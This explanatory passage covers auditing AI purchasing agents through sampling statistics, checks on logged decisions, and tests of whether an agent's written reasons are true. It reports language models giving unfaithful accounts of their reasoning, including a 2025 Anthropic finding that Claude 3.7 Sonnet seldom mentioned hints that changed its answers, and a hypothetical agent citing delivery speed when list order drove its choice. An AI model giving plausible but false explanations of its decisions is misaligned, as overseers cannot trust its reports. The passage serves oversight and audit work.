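An auditor can't investigate thousands of orders this thoroughly, so audits usually rely on samples. The formula used earlier for crash-free miles also gives the size of a sample. For 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of an agent's decisions are faulty, it gives

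n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The sample therefore needs 299 randomly chosen decisions, all free of faults. The 3/n rule gives almost the same answer, 300.

The size of the sample hardly depends on how many decisions the agent has made, provided there are many more than 299. But an agent that places 20,000 orders a day for a supermarket chain could pass with a fault rate just below 1%, which would mean nearly 200 faulty orders a day.

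Sampling is likely to miss rare, serious faults. If 20 of 100,000 purchases went to a fraudster, a sample of 299 has only about a 6% chance of including one. The auditor should therefore examine all payments to new bank accounts. Critical medicines should have a separate sample, because if insulin makes up 1% of orders, the overall sample would contain only about three insulin orders.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. The syringe order looks correct unless someone compares the pack size with the price list or the delivery. If the auditor recognises only half of the faults, finding none in 299 decisions supports a fault rate below 2%, not 1%.

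An auditor should choose the sample size and the rule for passing before looking at any records. Extending the sample after finding a fault makes a faulty agent more likely to pass. A sample designed to allow one fault needs 473 decisions to support the same claim. If the auditor instead checks 299 decisions and extends the sample to 473 only when one is faulty, an agent with a true fault rate of 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

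A sample from the log misses any decision that was never logged. The auditor should therefore also start from some invoices, deliveries and empty shelves and check that each has a matching record. The result applies only to the period and versions sampled. If the hospital introduced version 31 of its instructions in October, the auditor could not use a clean sample from September to assess that version.

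### The agent's own account

A language-model agent can write a reason for every order, but the reason may be wrong even when it is clear and plausible, so it is risky for a company to store it as the explanation. For the syringes, the agent might have written, "60 boxes restore five weeks' supply at current demand." That is wrong, and it doesn't mention the pack size.

Even a reason that fits the facts may not have influenced the decision, as the experiments on driving models showed. In 2025, Anthropic tested language models by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test its own agent to know.

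An auditor can test an agent's stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose an agent writes that it chose supplier B because B delivers faster. The auditor makes B's delivery slower than A's, and the agent still chooses B. The auditor then restores the delivery times and lists the suppliers in a different order, and the agent chooses A. The position in the list caused the choice, although the agent would probably never give that as its reason.

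The written reason can still serve as a warning, for example if it shows that the agent misunderstood its instructions. But a company that has to explain a suspension to a courier should use the recorded inputs, the rules and the tests, not an explanation generated by the model.

### Turning the reasoning into steps

Another approach is to make the model follow a fixed procedure and save the result of each step. Pehlke and Jansen (2025) tested this in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* on a real logistics problem, transporting clothing from Shanghai to shops in the Nordic countries. They used GPT-5 and an established planning method, Frederic Vester's Sensitivity Model.

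The model lists relevant factors, such as fuel prices, from the viewpoints of different people involved. It then scores how strongly each factor influences every other one, from 0 to 3, and marks the influence as positive or negative. Ordinary software adds up the strengths and labels each factor. A factor is active if it influences others more than average and receives less influence than average, reactive if the reverse is true, critical if it is above average on both, and buffering if it is above average on neither. A person can inspect every score and repeat every addition.

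Pehlke and Jansen ran the procedure 100 times and compared the results with a 2012 human study of the same transport problem. On average, the model matched 55.5% of the human study's 26 factors, but individual runs ranged from 23.1% to 80.8%. It matched 62.9% of the 18 factors about the transport system itself and 38.8% of the eight about the company's internal affairs, which the prompt hardly covered. When a factor matched, the model gave it the same role as the human study 56.6% of the time.

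The 55.5% is hard to judge without a second human group for comparison, because two groups of experts would also disagree. The matching was also fairly generous, since one broad factor from the model could match several human ones. The range is a problem regardless, because a company that ran the procedure once could get an analysis that found fewer than a quarter of the factors, even though it had recorded every step.

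A small difference in one score can change a factor's role. Suppose the only factors are fuel price, freight cost and delivery speed. Fuel price influences freight cost with a strength of 3 and delivery speed with a strength of 1, while freight cost and delivery speed influence each other with a strength of 2. Delivery speed is reactive because it receives a total influence of 3, above the average of 2.7, and exerts 2, below the average. If the model scores delivery speed's influence on freight cost as 3, both averages rise to 3. Delivery speed now exerts and receives 3, so it is above average on neither measure and becomes buffering. An auditor can confirm both calculations but can't tell from the record whether 2 or 3 was the right score.

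Pehlke and Jansen also had a version of GPT-5 grade the analyses. It gave the model's work an average of 92.97 out of 100 and the human study 93. The grades mainly reflect how complete and coherent each analysis was, so an analysis can score highly while differing from the human study on nearly half of the factors. A grader from the same family as the model may also give higher grades to work like its own.

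Pehlke and Jansen do not try to make the model's internal computations transparent. The saved steps show more than an ordinary written reason does, because they include the factors and scores that led to a recommendation, but they don't show why the model gave a score of 2. A company that uses this method for an important decision should run it many times, look for scores that change the recommendation, and ask people who know the business to settle those scores.
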